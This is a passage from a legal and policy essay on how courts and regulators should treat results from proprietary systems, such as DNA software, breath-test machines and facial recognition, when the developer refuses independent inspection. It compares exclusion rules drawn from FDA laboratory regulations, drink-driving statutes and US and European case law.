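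Nicole Owens, who runs the federal defender office in Idaho, supported Rule 707 in a letter that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules included in its May agenda. She warned that when a system is proprietary, the judge and the defence may both be unable to tell whether its reliability can be assessed. Secrecy could then become a way to avoid expert scrutiny, she argued, although it should lead to more. The Justice Department had pointed to the small number of reported cases. Owens replied that trial judges often rule on this evidence without a written opinion, so a search of appeal decisions will miss most of the disputes.

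Owens asked for less than a flat bar. The rule would only require a judge to find that there was enough information to assess reliability. She assured the committee that it would not exclude any category of evidence or force vendors to disclose source code. It could still keep out a result when the developer had refused access and published little, but a developer with good published studies could refuse every evaluator and still have its results admitted.

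Thomas Allman, a retired lawyer, came closer to proposing a bar in his January testimony to the committee, printed in *Hearing on Proposed Amendments to Rule 609 and New Rule 707* (2026). He thought the rule premature, but if the committee went ahead, he wanted it to focus on output that even a system's makers cannot explain. He suggested presuming such output inadmissible until someone credibly explains it. Unlike a test based on access, Allman's would exclude the output of a model that anyone may download but nobody understands, and could admit the output of a secret program whose developer sends a persuasive witness.

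Courts already reach a similar result when an expert relies on a tool he cannot explain. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a Delaware patent case, a damages expert used a commercial product that scored each patent's importance. He couldn't say how the product calculated the scores, and the judge found his use of it unreliable. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules attributes the ruling to the missing explanation, not to any proof that a score was wrong.

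### Paying for a vendor's refusal

The Justice Department raised the objection that prosecutors are most likely to make. It told the committee in a letter that parties often don't control the tools they use, and that a rule focused on internal workings would give opponents a "wedge" for demanding access to a vendor's property. A flat rule would also penalize the prosecution for the vendor's refusal.

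Barring reliance is unfair to a prosecutor who first hears of the software when the case file arrives. It is less unfair to the state, since a public laboratory chose the product and signed the contract. The laboratory could have required the vendor to allow inspection under a protective order, and bought elsewhere if the vendor refused. The defendant had no say in the purchase or its terms. If the loss has to fall on someone other than the vendor, it makes more sense to put it on the side that could have prevented it.

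The department also argued that general validation by an outsider, such as a university, is "meaningless" for forensic software because each laboratory has its own instruments, staff and settings. It offered this as a reason to deny opponents access. But if a study done elsewhere is such weak evidence about this laboratory, the prosecution in the DNA case can't rely much on the developer's published studies either. The argument would also make it more important for the defence expert to test the program as the laboratory runs it.

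### Safety studies from closed laboratories

A company normally has to send the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) laboratory studies of a new drug's safety before it can sell the drug. In the 1970s the agency's inspectors found that laboratories had run some of these studies too badly to establish that a product was safe, according to FDA's manual for inspectors, *Good Laboratory Practice (Nonclinical Laboratories)* (2025). The agency issued rules on laboratory practice in 1978. One of them, 21 CFR 58.15, requires laboratories to let FDA staff inspect their premises, records and specimens at reasonable times.

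If a laboratory refuses an inspection, the FDA "will not consider" the study in support of an application. The agency doesn't have to find anything wrong with the study or weigh the laboratory's reasons. But the same paragraph of the regulation leaves in place any other legal duty to send the agency the results.

Suppose a study finds liver tumours in rats and the laboratory then refuses to let inspectors in. The company can no longer use the study to help get its drug approved, but it may still have to submit it, and nothing in the paragraph stops the FDA from taking the tumours into account. This matters because if a refusal excluded the study for all purposes, a laboratory could bury bad results by refusing an inspection.

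The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has its own versions, and small differences in their wording affect how well they prevent this. FDA's *Scope and Authority* sets the drug rule beside the industrial chemicals rule. FindLaw's *§ 40.160.15 Inspection of a testing facility* reproduces the pesticide rule, and CustomsMobile has the fuels rule.

| Rule | Products | What the data cannot do after a refusal |
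|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR 58.15(b) | Drugs, medical devices, food additives and other FDA products | Support an application for a research or marketing permit |
| 40 CFR 160.15(b) | Pesticides | Support an application for a research or marketing permit |
| 40 CFR 792.15(b) | Industrial chemicals | Show that the chemical does not present a risk |
| 40 CFR 79.60 | Fuels and fuel additives | Show that the substance does or does not present a risk |

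The asymmetry is clearest in the chemicals rule. After a refusal, the EPA won't accept the data as proof of safety, but it can still treat them as a sign of danger. Under the fuels rule, the agency can't treat the data as reliable evidence of either safety or harm. A laboratory with unfavorable results therefore has less to lose by refusing, although the company must still give the agency those results.

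A regulator in the release case should copy the chemicals rule. The regulator would disregard the developer's announcement that its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, because the developer turned the evaluator away. But if the developer's own files contained a test in which the model did help, the regulator could demand that test and act on it. However, the FDA's rule has force because a company needs the agency's permission to sell a drug. If a developer can release a model without anyone's approval, it loses little when a regulator refuses to consider its safety test.

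The FDA also accepts that one company may bear the consequences of another's refusal. Drug companies often hire outside laboratories, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2023) defines the testing facility as whoever conducts the study. If a hired laboratory refuses inspection, the drug company can't rely on the study, even if it wanted the inspection to go ahead. The company must tell the laboratory beforehand that the work has to comply with the rules. It can also require inspection access in the contract, as a police laboratory could when it buys software.

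FDA inspectors treat a partial refusal as a total one. The agency's manual gives the example of a laboratory that won't let them see or copy its standard operating procedures. The rule prevents a laboratory from offering everything except the records that matter. Under the same rule for AI systems, a developer that supplied its source code but withheld its training data would lose as much as one that supplied nothing. A much less strict rule would count partial access as a refusal only when the evaluator could not answer the question at issue.

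The FDA can be this strict because its regulations specify in advance who may inspect and what they may see. Only authorised officials may enter, and their right of access covers records that the laboratory already has to keep. Laboratories may withhold what their quality-assurance staff wrote about problems, presumably so that those staff keep writing candidly. AI systems have no comparable regulations. If courts adopted a flat rule without them, a lawyer could ask for exactly what the developer was sure to refuse and then move to exclude the result. This is probably the most serious practical problem with the rule, and fixing it takes careful drafting.

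The agency is more lenient with some laboratories that have broken the rules. When it disqualifies a laboratory, it may presume that the laboratory's existing studies are unacceptable, but a company can still use a study if it shows that the violations did not affect it, according to eCFR's *§ 58.210 Actions upon disqualification*. Section 58.15(b) has no such exception after a refusal. An inspection tells the FDA roughly what went wrong and lets it judge which studies were affected, whereas a refusal leaves it with only the laboratory's own account. This explains the stricter rule, even though refusing an inspection seems less serious than proven violations.

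### A driver's right to a second test

Drink-driving law deals with evidence that soon disappears. Blood alcohol usually falls by about 0.015 percentage points an hour. A driver who measures 0.09 at one in the morning, just over the usual American limit of 0.08, will be at about 0.075 an hour later and will have no alcohol left to measure by breakfast. If the police prevent a second test that night, the driver can never prove what it would have shown.

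In Kansas, a driver who has taken a police test must have a reasonable opportunity for another test by a physician of the driver's choice. If the officer refuses to permit it, the police test "shall not be competent in evidence" (Kansas Legislature, *8-1004. Same; additional test by own physician; effect of denial*, 2023). The statute has no exception for an officer with a good reason or for a police test that was probably accurate. The state's Supreme Court explained in *State v May* (Kansas Courts) that even a driver who gives too little breath for a proper reading may ask for the second test.

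Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *2006 Minnesota Statutes* (2006), the police test result remains admissible when a driver fails to get a second test, unless the officer prevented or denied that test. The driver must get the second sample at the place of custody, at no expense to the state.

Georgia's courts have addressed the problem in more detail. A driver there may have a qualified person of his choice run a test in addition to the official one, and police must not obstruct it. An unjustified denial makes the official result inadmissible, as the state's Court of Appeals restated in *State v. Braunecker*. The driver does not have to show that the additional test would have produced a lower result.

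What counts as "unjustified" is open to dispute. Under the statute, a "justifiable failure or inability" to get the extra test also does not keep the official one out of evidence. Beasley (1989) quoted this passage in *Gordon v. State*, a convicted driver's appeal. Georgia judges have considered practical matters such as whether the driver could pay for the test, how long it would take and how far away the chosen hospital was.

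Courts still enforce the rule despite the exception. In *Joel v. The State* (FindLaw), the trial judge admitted the official test result although the officer had refused to accommodate a request for a blood test. The appeal court found the refusal unjustified and reversed. In another case, the trial judge excluded Kevin Howard's breath test because Howard had been given no chance to get a blood test. The prosecution appealed and lost, in an opinion by Judge Mikell.

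Georgia's version is probably the better model for AI cases. Under it, the person who was denied a test does not have to prove prejudice, but the side that refused can justify its refusal. A developer could offer a justification for turning down a vague request on the eve of trial, or one from an evaluator with no secure place to keep the code, but would find it much harder to justify rejecting a qualified expert who had agreed to a protective order.

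The comparison has two weaknesses. The officer who blocks the blood test works for the side that wants to use the breath test, so cases under these laws don't involve an uncooperative outside company. And the driver has a right to a second measurement, which does not require opening up the breath-test machine. The closest equivalent in the DNA case is running a rival program on the same data, which the developer can't prevent. In *People v. Hillary* (2016), a New York murder case, the program STRmix linked the defendant to DNA from the victim's fingernails, while TrueAllele found no statistical support for a match. Such a disagreement can be useful, but it shows only that at least one program is wrong or overconfident, and finding out which one, and why, may still require access to the code.

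### A justified refusal with a consequence

In early 2015 the FBI took over Playpen, a website for sharing images of child sexual abuse, and kept it running for about two weeks. The site was on Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses, so the FBI identified visitors by sending software to their computers. One visitor it identified was Jay Michaud, a school employee in Washington state.

Michaud's lawyers wanted all of the code. The government gave them some of it but withheld the exploit, the part that got past the browser's security. The defence said it needed the exploit to learn whether the software had done more than the warrant allowed, and whether it had left the computer open to someone else who could have planted files.

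In *United States v. Michaud*, Judge Robert Bryan first ordered the government to disclose the exploit. After hearing from the government in private, he accepted that it had good reason to keep the exploit secret, but he still believed that the defence needed it. So in May 2016 he let the government keep its secret and excluded the evidence that the software had produced, along with everything found in the search that followed. The prosecution appealed, then dropped the charges in March 2017, saying that it had to choose between disclosing classified information and dismissing the case.

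*Michaud* is the strongest judicial precedent for barring reliance because the judge did not treat exclusion as a punishment. A refusal can be entirely proper and still leave the other side unable to defend itself, and when that happened he made the side with the secret bear the disadvantage. The same reasoning would apply to a DNA company that refuses access because of a real fear of leaks.

The case also shows the harm the rule can do. The charges were very serious, and nobody had shown that the software malfunctioned. Other judges in the Playpen prosecutions were less willing to go this far. In *United States v. Matish* (2016), for example, a federal judge in Virginia refused to order disclosure of the exploit. Bryan himself did not treat the refusal as enough, since he excluded the evidence only after finding that the code was material to the defence.

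### Breath tests in Massachusetts

Hundreds of Massachusetts drivers joined a challenge to the Alcotest 9510, the breath-test machine that police used across the state. In *Commonwealth v. Ananias* (2017), Judge Robert Brennan found that the machine was reliable. But the state laboratory that calibrated it had no written procedures for roughly the first two years, so he barred prosecutors from using results from that period unless they proved in the individual case that the calibration was sound.

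Later that year it emerged that the laboratory had withheld hundreds of records from the defence, including records of failed calibrations. A state investigation found that it had done so deliberately. Brennan had therefore ruled on reliability without some of the most important evidence. In 2019 he barred results from the machines until the laboratory made reforms, including seeking outside accreditation.

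In *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023), the state's highest court extended the consequences to about 27,000 people who had already been convicted. Prosecutors may not use a test from a machine that the laboratory certified between June 2011 and April 2019, even at a retrial. The court presumed serious government misconduct in all of these cases, so nobody has to prove it again. A person who pleaded guilty still has to show a reasonable probability that they would have gone to trial if they had known about the misconduct.

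The episode helps supporters of a flat rule because the laboratory was hiding the very evidence the drivers needed to show prejudice. Before the records came out, a court that required proof of a calibration failure would have wrongly ruled against the drivers. But the court in *Hallinan* acted because of misconduct, which is a more conventional reason for exclusion than lack of access. It also excluded a great deal of sound evidence, since Brennan had found the machine reliable and many of the thousands of tests from those eight years were presumably accurate.

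### Authorities that cannot check their supplier

Outside criminal trials, the rule usually bars a public body from basing decisions on a system it cannot verify. The Houston school district used a program called EVAAS to estimate from test scores how much each teacher had improved their pupils' learning, and teachers could lose their jobs over poor scores. The software's owner, SAS, treated the calculations as a trade secret and would not show them to the teachers or even the district. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores.

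In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were right. The district also did not correct mistakes once the scores were final. According to its own guidance, correcting one teacher's score would mean running the whole analysis again, which could change everybody else's.

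The judge saw no need to make SAS give up its secrets. He wrote that if a public body makes important employment decisions with a secret algorithm that denies people due process, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy ...". This is a good answer to the complaint that access rules destroy intellectual property. The Houston district could keep buying the software, but it could not dismiss people based on its results.

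The case settled before trial, so there was no final judgment. The district agreed not to use such scores to end a teacher's contract for as long as the teacher could not verify them. This is very nearly a flat bar on reliance, and it ends if SAS ever discloses enough for teachers to verify their scores. The district could accept it because principals can judge teachers in other ways, such as by watching lessons. A police laboratory with one degraded sample has fewer alternatives.

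The English Court of Appeal dealt with a similar supplier in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Ed Bridges challenged the force's use of live facial recognition, which scanned passers-by and compared them with a watchlist. He won on several grounds, including that the force had not taken proper account of the risk of discrimination, as public bodies must, because it had never found out whether the software made more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities. The manufacturer would not reveal details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The court called this understandable but said the force still had to meet its own duty, which it could not delegate to a supplier.

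The force's failure to check whether the software was biased was enough for the court to rule against it. Bridges did not have to show that the software was biased, and the judges did not find that it was. The remedy, however, was only a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully. The court did not forbid facial recognition, and it left the force free to meet its duty either by independent testing or by seeing the manufacturer's data.

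The force and London's Metropolitan Police later had the National Physical Laboratory test the software on people of different backgrounds. Its 2023 report found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between groups at the setting the police recommended, although at lower settings the software produced more false matches for Black people. The testers established this by running the software on faces whose identities they already knew, without seeing the data the manufacturer had withheld.

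## The case for excluding results only where prejudice is shown

Supporters of a case-by-case rule would exclude a result only if the missing examination could have mattered and no milder remedy would repair the harm. They want to avoid losing tools that later do well in testing. If a court had permanently barred South Wales Police from using facial recognition because the manufacturer kept its training data secret, the force would have lost a tool in which independent testers later found no significant bias at the recommended setting.

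### When a refusal does harm

A refusal changes the outcome only if the decision turns on the result, an examination would have exposed a serious fault, and nobody would have caught that fault in another way. If the probabilities of these are $a$, $b$ and $c$, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, the chance that the refusal changed the outcome is

$$a \times b \times c.$$

The chance that a refusal changes the verdict can vary widely. Suppose, using invented numbers for the DNA case, that there is a 90% chance that the verdict depends on the software, a 5% chance that an inspection would expose a serious fault, and an 80% chance that the defence's other checks would miss it. The refusal then has a 3.6% chance of changing the verdict, or about one in 28, which is high when the mistake would be a wrongful conviction. If a university laboratory had already tested the program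 thoroughly on similar mixtures, so that the chance of finding a serious fault was only 0.2%, the chance of a changed verdict would fall to about one in 700. A flat rule would exclude the result in both cases, and in the second the prosecution would almost certainly lose good evidence.

The argument for requiring a showing of prejudice is strongest when independent testing has already made a fault in the system unlikely. It is weaker when the refusal is harmless only because there is plenty of other evidence. If three witnesses and a fingerprint also connect the defendant to the scene, the refusal probably does not matter, but excluding the system's DNA result would not weaken the prosecution's case much either.

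A refusal is also often reversible. The source code still exists, so a judge can order an inspection or postpone the trial while the parties negotiate one. If the court excludes the result before trying these steps, it loses evidence that the defence might have been able to test properly a month later.

Supporters of a flat rule could reply that developers will gamble on refusing. The developer in the earlier example has a result worth \$10 million and expects to keep \$7 million of that value by allowing an inspection. If courts exclude the result after more than 30% of refusals, and otherwise give it full weight, refusing is worth less than \$7 million, so the developer should still allow the inspection. It might refuse when it can predict that a court will find no prejudice, but if the court is right, those refusals do little damage. The objection is stronger if courts often miss real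 prejudice, which is a serious possibility when the person who has to prove it has never seen the system.

### Lost evidence in US constitutional law

The US Supreme Court's closest decisions concern evidence that police failed to keep. *California v. Trombetta* (1984) arose from four drunk-driving arrests in which officers used a breath-test machine called the Intoxilyzer. All four drivers had readings well above 0.10%, the level at which California presumed a driver to be drunk. The officers kept no breath samples, although a state-approved kit would have let them, and the drivers argued that they could have used samples to challenge the readings. A state appeals court agreed and gave two of the drivers new trials and barred the readings in the other two cases.

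The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that a state's constitutional duty to preserve evidence applies only if two conditions are met:

- the evidence had exculpatory value, meaning that it tended to clear the accused, and this was apparent before anyone destroyed it;
- the defendant could not get comparable evidence by other reasonably available means.

The drivers met neither condition. California's health department had certified the machine, and each driver's two readings had to agree within 0.02, so a stored sample would almost always have confirmed the result. The drivers also had other ways to challenge the machine. State procedures let them inspect it, along with its weekly calibration results and some of the calibration samples. They could cross-examine the officer about operating errors, and they could bring evidence of interference from radio waves or from chemicals in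 the blood of people on diets, the only two known sources.

*Trombetta* supports a case-by-case rule because the Court considered how much the missing test would have added. The Court was confident that it would have added very little, but that confidence came from checks that may not be available for a closed system. The DNA defendant can't inspect the program, and most of the published studies come from the company that sells it. A judge who applied the same reasoning to that program could reach the opposite conclusion.

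The Court also refused to count California's option of a second test by an independent expert as an alternative, because nothing in the record showed that anyone had told the drivers about it. A prosecutor who argues that the defence could have used another program should therefore have to show that this was a realistic option at the time. The Court left states free to adopt stricter rules, such as the Kansas and Georgia laws on second tests.

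Four years later, in *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the US Supreme Court made such cases much harder for defendants to win. In 1983, a man abducted and sexually assaulted a ten-year-old boy. Police refrigerated the hospital swabs but not the boy's clothes, and nobody examined the clothes until January 1985, when tests on the semen stains could not identify the attacker. The boy had picked Larry Youngblood out of a set of photos, and a jury convicted him. Experts testified that prompt tests on properly stored clothing might have cleared him completely.

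The Court upheld the conviction. It said that good faith does not excuse the prosecution for withholding evidence it knows to be favourable and important. But when police lose evidence that is only "potentially useful", meaning that it might have helped the defendant if someone had tested it, he has no due process claim unless he can show that they acted in bad faith. The majority did not want courts to have to guess at the contents of lost evidence, or police to have to keep everything that might conceivably matter.

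A defendant whose expert has not been allowed to examine a program will struggle to show prejudice, because before the inspection the defence can say only that it might find a fault. A company that sincerely wants to protect a trade secret is not acting in bad faith either.

Under *Illinois v. Fisher* (2004), a defendant must prove that police destroyed "potentially useful" evidence in bad faith, even if he had requested the evidence and it was central to the charge. Police in that case destroyed a bag of white powder that several tests had identified as cocaine. The defendant's request for the evidence was still pending, and he had been a fugitive for more than ten years. *Chapter 57*, the Alameda County District Attorney's outline of evidence law, records that the Court treated the powder as potentially useful evidence.

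Two of the separate opinions in *Youngblood* are more useful for thinking about AI systems. Justice Stevens agreed with the result but thought the bad-faith rule too broad, because losing evidence could sometimes make a trial unfair even if the police meant well. He saw little prejudice in this case, partly because the trial judge had told jurors they could infer that any lost evidence would have hurt the state's case. The jury convicted anyway, which suggested to him that the evidence would not have mattered.

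Justice Blackmun dissented. He thought it unreasonable to make a defendant prove the contents of evidence he lacked because of the state's mistake. He said judges should instead consider the type of evidence, whether that type could clear someone, and whether the defence had anything equivalent. In his view, semen from the attacker clearly met this test.

In 2000, newer DNA tests on the surviving evidence cleared Youngblood. The DNA profile later matched another man, who was convicted of the crime. Stevens had treated the jurors' verdict as a sign that the lost evidence was unimportant, but they had convicted an innocent man.

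Blackmun's approach adapts well to a refused inspection. A judge can ask whether code review can find the type of fault the defence is worried about, even without knowing what the program's code contains. The audit that exposed the FST program's undocumented step is good evidence that it can.

### A real opportunity to comment

European judges have paid less attention to bad faith. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing, and the European Court of Human Rights decides whether a country has provided one. The court's leading case on experts is *Mantovanelli v. France* (1997).

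Jocelyne Mantovanelli was 20 when she entered hospital in Nancy with an infected thumb. She had a series of operations, each under a general anaesthetic that included halothane, and died of hepatitis in March 1982. Her parents blamed the halothane and sued the hospital. The court appointed an expert, who interviewed five hospital staff, including the anaesthetist and the surgeon who had performed the last operation. French law required him to tell the parents when the interviews would take place, but he did not. He also relied on documents they had not seen. He found that the hospital had used halothane properly, and the parents lost.

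The French courts accepted that the expert had broken the rules but saw no need to discard his report, since the parents could criticise it in court. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed by five votes to four. The majority said that parties have no general right to attend an expert's interviews or see all his documents, but they must have a real opportunity to comment effectively on the main evidence. The parents had not had that opportunity. The expert had answered the same question the court had to decide, in a technical field the judges did not know, so his report was likely to have a "preponderant influence" on their view of the facts.

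Three of the dissenters pointed out that the parents had had more than three years to hire their own medical expert and challenge the report. This is a fair objection, and a developer could raise a similar one against a defence team that never tried another program or commissioned its own tests. The majority answered that a late challenge was a poor substitute for questioning the staff before the expert had made up his mind.

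The Strasbourg court awarded the parents their costs but did not order the French courts to exclude the report. It held that its judgment was enough compensation for the unfairness, and said it could not speculate about how the case would otherwise have ended. So the parents could establish a breach without proving that they would have won.

In *Steffensen* (2003), the European Court of Justice connected this test to the exclusion of evidence. German inspectors took jars of sausages from shops six times between 1997 and 1999, and laboratories reported that the sausages were of lower quality than the labels claimed. The inspectors left a second sample at each shop so that someone could check the analysis, but none reached the manufacturer or Joachim Steffensen, who supervised its products. Shops generally kept the samples for only about a month. The local authority fined Steffensen 500 marks.

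An EU directive gave him the right to a second opinion. The German and Danish governments argued that manufacturers could use their contracts to make shops tell them about inspections. The Court replied that a right which depended on a private contract would not be guaranteed. A police laboratory that said its software contract prevented an inspection would be making a similar argument, although no equivalent directive gives defendants in DNA cases a right to inspect code.

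The Court still declined to exclude the laboratory results automatically. National law governs whether evidence is admissible, as long as it does not make EU rights practically impossible to exercise or treat them worse than similar domestic rights. The German court had to ask whether the evidence concerned a technical field outside the judges' knowledge, whether it was likely to be the main influence on their findings, and whether Steffensen still had a real opportunity to comment on it. If admitting the results was likely to make the hearing unfair, the German court had to exclude them.

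This is probably the clearest model for a case-by-case rule. A judge considers whether the person can still challenge the evidence adequately, and must exclude the evidence if they can't. Neither the missing second opinion nor the inspectors' good faith decides the matter on its own.

### Evidence from secret methods

EncroChat sold encrypted phones that many drug traffickers used. In 2020, French police infiltrated the network with Dutch help and a French court's permission, and passed messages from it to other countries. France would not explain exactly how the police had infiltrated it, citing national defence secrecy. In one Berlin case, according to Computer Weekly, prosecutors gave the defence only 120 pages of a legal file that had more than 1,800.

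The Berlin court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *M.N. (EncroChat)* (2024). Most of the ruling concerned which authority may request evidence from another country and on what conditions. But it also required criminal courts to disregard evidence if the accused cannot comment on it effectively and it is likely to have a preponderant influence on the findings of fact. The Court's press release describes this duty as applying to evidence that authorities obtained in breach of the directive on cross-border investigations, so it may not extend to every secret method.

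The ruling left the hardest part to trial judges. Partouche and Berthélémy (2024), a Paris lawyer and a policy adviser at the digital-rights group EDRi, point out that only the trial court can assess whether the defence can comment effectively. It is unclear how much information a defendant needs for that. One defendant may have enough if he can read his alleged messages and deny writing them, while another needs to know how the police linked a username to his phone.

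A Lithuanian article on the judgment, *Europos Sąjungos Teisingumo Teismo 2024 m. balandžio 30 d. sprendimas EncroChat byloje*, takes a much stricter view, arguing that hiding the essential technical details deprives defendants of an effective chance to respond and so makes the data inadmissible in Lithuania. On that reading, the case-by-case test almost automatically excludes the evidence whenever the method is secret. The Berlin court later ruled that prosecutors could not use the messages against a drugs suspect, according to Computer Weekly's *German court finds hacked EncroChat phone evidence inadmissible*.

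*Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023) is the closest case to a refused independent evaluation. Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a former teacher, was convicted of belonging to a terrorist organisation, mainly on evidence that he had used the messaging app ByLock. Turkey's intelligence agency had obtained the data from the app's server and kept it for months before handing it to prosecutors. Yalçınkaya received officials' reports based on the data, but the courts never answered his requests for the raw data or for an independent examination of it.

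The European Court of Human Rights accepted that there might have been good reasons to withhold the raw data. It also found insufficient basis to doubt that the applicant had used ByLock, because phone company records supported this. But it found the trial unfair by 16 votes to one, according to the press release it issued with the judgment, *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences* (2023).

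The phone records could show that he had connected to the app, but not that only members of the organisation used it. The Turkish courts relied on the ByLock data for both points, so the phone records left the more damaging one untested. The same thing could happen in the DNA case if an open program confirmed that the defendant's DNA might be in the mixture but did not support a ratio of one million.

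Under *Yalçınkaya*, a court that allows evidence to stay secret must provide safeguards that make up for the harm to the defence. The Turkish courts had not told Yalçınkaya why he could not have the raw data or why an independent examination was unnecessary, and they had not properly addressed his other doubts about the data's integrity. The appeal court gave judgment before it had received his decrypted messages. The European Court of Human Rights did not decide whether he should have had the raw data, and Statewatch's *ByLock prosecutions and the right to fair trial in Turkey* criticises the judgment for leaving important questions about digital evidence unanswered.

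In 2025 the same court found that Turkey had violated the fair-trial rights of another 239 people convicted on ByLock evidence, as Courthouse News' *Using an encrypted messaging app isn't enough evidence of terrorism* (2025) reported. But a finding of prejudice does not help much if the court that has to act on it won't do so. A Turkish court reaffirmed Yalçınkaya's own conviction, according to The Arrested Lawyers Initiative, a campaign group.

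### The factors that recur

The weight of the result is central in Europe, where "preponderant influence" appears in three of the four cases. A judge should ask what would be left of the case without the result. Under *Fisher*, by contrast, a defendant must prove bad faith even when the lost evidence was essential. That rule may be tolerable when police lose evidence by accident, but it makes little sense as a general test of prejudice.

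A refusal of access can be harmless if another available check would catch the same kind of error. For example, running a second DNA program tests whether the answer depends on the choice of program, but it may not help if both programs rely on the same doubtful assumption about how many people contributed to the mixture.

The reason for the refusal helps a court decide whether anyone deserves a penalty. It also affects which cures are possible, because a supervised inspection might address a genuine fear of leaks. But it has almost no bearing on how badly the refusal hurt the defence. The defendant is equally unable to check the number whether the reason was good or bad, so *Youngblood* gives the reason too much weight.

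Delay can hurt either side. The Mantovanellis' first request for an expert failed partly because their lawyer had waited more than three months to make it, which the judge took as a sign that it was not urgent. They objected to the eventual report within two weeks of receiving it. In *Steffensen*, the problem was the authorities' delay, since a second sample is useless to a manufacturer that hears about it after the shop has thrown it away. A similar risk arises when an AI developer replaces its model every few months. An evaluator who asks for access in March and gets it in September may be given a different version from the one that produced the result, unless someone has ordered the developer to keep the old one.

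Finally, a judge should consider whether postponing the case or ordering access would cure the harm. *Trombetta* distinguishes withheld evidence, which a court can make available for a new trial, from destroyed evidence, which forces the court to either end the prosecution or suppress what may be the state's best proof. Most refusals by AI developers resemble withheld evidence and can be cured. A judge should therefore try an order first and exclude the result if the order fails, comes too late or is beyond the court's power.

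### The DNA case under both sets of tests

In the DNA case, the expert asked for access in good time, the company refused, and little other evidence connects the defendant to the scene. The US column below covers only the constitutional tests, applied by analogy because they were written for evidence that police had lost.

| Step | *Trombetta* and *Youngblood* | European tests |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct matters | The state's. The laboratory never had the code and the developer is a private company | Mainly how the court handles the evidence, even if someone else caused the problem |
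| Weight of the result | High, but this does not remove the need to prove bad faith | High, so the result is likely to have a preponderant influence |
| What the defence must show about the code | That its value to the defence was already apparent | That the defence cannot comment effectively without a further check |
| Other checks | An open program and cross-examination count against the claim | They count only if they allow an effective challenge to this result |
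| The trade-secret reason | Probably defeats any claim of bad faith | May justify secrecy, but the court must explain it and provide safeguards |
| Likely outcome | No constitutional remedy | An independent examination if possible, and a strong argument for exclusion if not |

An American defendant who loses the constitutional argument can still argue that the result is unreliable under Rule 702 or ask for a subpoena. A European defendant has a better argument, but no guaranteed right to exclusion. *Steffensen* applies where EU law governs the case, which it may not in an ordinary murder trial. The European Court of Human Rights judges the fairness of the whole trial, usually years later, and leaves the admission of evidence to national courts.

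Small changes to the facts about the laboratory can change the remedy, even when the company's refusal is the same. If the laboratory had a report showing that the program fails on mixtures like this one, US law would require the prosecution to disclose it, whether or not the prosecution had acted in good faith. If the laboratory had a copy of the code and deleted it to stop the defence from finding a known fault, the defendant could prove bad faith and might have the result excluded or the case dismissed.

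Other changes to the facts would matter more in Europe. If the police also had clear video of the defendant committing the crime, the DNA result would be unlikely to have a preponderant influence, so a court could admit it despite the same refusal. If the expert had first asked for the code the day before trial, a judge might reasonably offer a short postponement instead of excluding the result. And if an accredited laboratory had tested the exact version of the software on similar mixtures and let the expert question its staff, she might be able to comment effectively without reading any code.

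### Prejudice without an opposing party

All of these tests depend on somebody contesting the evidence. In *Steffensen*, Denmark and the European Commission said that the right to a fair hearing did not apply because the case concerned an administrative act. The Court rejected this argument, but only because the laboratory results had become evidence in an appeal before a judge. When a regulator accepts a developer's safety claim and does nothing, there may never be an appeal, because the developer has no reason to complain and the people the model might harm don't yet know that they are the ones at risk.

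Prejudice in the release case therefore has to mean harm to the soundness of the regulator's decision. It would be a mistake to ask whether the outside test would *probably* have changed that decision, as the Ninth Circuit does with verdicts. Suppose that 10% of models like this one are dangerous, and that the developer's test misses 30% of dangerous models but never raises a false alarm. The chance that a model which passed is dangerous is

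$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.30}{0.10 \times 0.30 + 0.90} \approx 3.2\%.$$

If the outside evaluator would catch 70% of the dangerous models that the developer missed, there is about a 2.3% chance that the refusal has hidden a real danger. No court would call that probable, but a regulator should still want the test if the harm it could prevent is more than about 44 times the cost of running it and waiting for the result. If a model might help someone make a pathogen, the harm could easily exceed 44 times the cost of several weeks' delay.

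The numbers are made up, and a regulator would rarely know the real ones. Blackmun's approach is more practical because it is based on the type of examination. The regulator could ask whether tests of the proposed type find this danger, whether it can get comparable information elsewhere, and whether a bad result would change what it does. In the release case the answers are probably yes, no and yes, since the public version's safeguards can hide the underlying model's capabilities. The regulator should then postpone its own decision if it can, and disregard the announcement if the developer still refuses.

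For the most dangerous capabilities, requiring proof of prejudice in each case comes close to excluding results automatically, because almost any competent outside test has a realistic chance of preventing an enormous loss. The case-by-case rule is more useful for ordinary claims. A company buying software to read invoices can run 2,000 of its own invoices through the product and count the mistakes, so it loses very little if the developer refuses to let an outside laboratory check the advertised accuracy.

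## The case for admitting results and weighing them

Developers and prosecutors argue that courts should judge a closed system by testing it instead of reading its code, as a company can do with invoice software. A judge would admit the system's result if testing supported it, and the other side would challenge it through cross-examination and its own experts. The jury would give the result less weight if nobody outside the developer's company had examined the system.

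### Testing the program instead of reading it

Cybergenetics, the Pittsburgh company that makes the DNA analysis program TrueAllele, has argued for years that defendants do not need its source code. Its founder, Mark Perlin, says scientists test such a program's accuracy by running it on DNA mixtures of known composition. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code. At ten lines an hour, one person would need about eight and a half years to read it, and would still have to run the program to learn how often it gets mixtures wrong. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

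A test on known samples measures the error that matters to the jury, whereas a code review may find hundreds of questionable lines that never change a likelihood ratio. But this argument assumes that someone other than the developer can run the test. In the DNA case, the developer refused to let the defence expert read the code or run the program, so it can't fairly tell her to test the program instead of reading the code.

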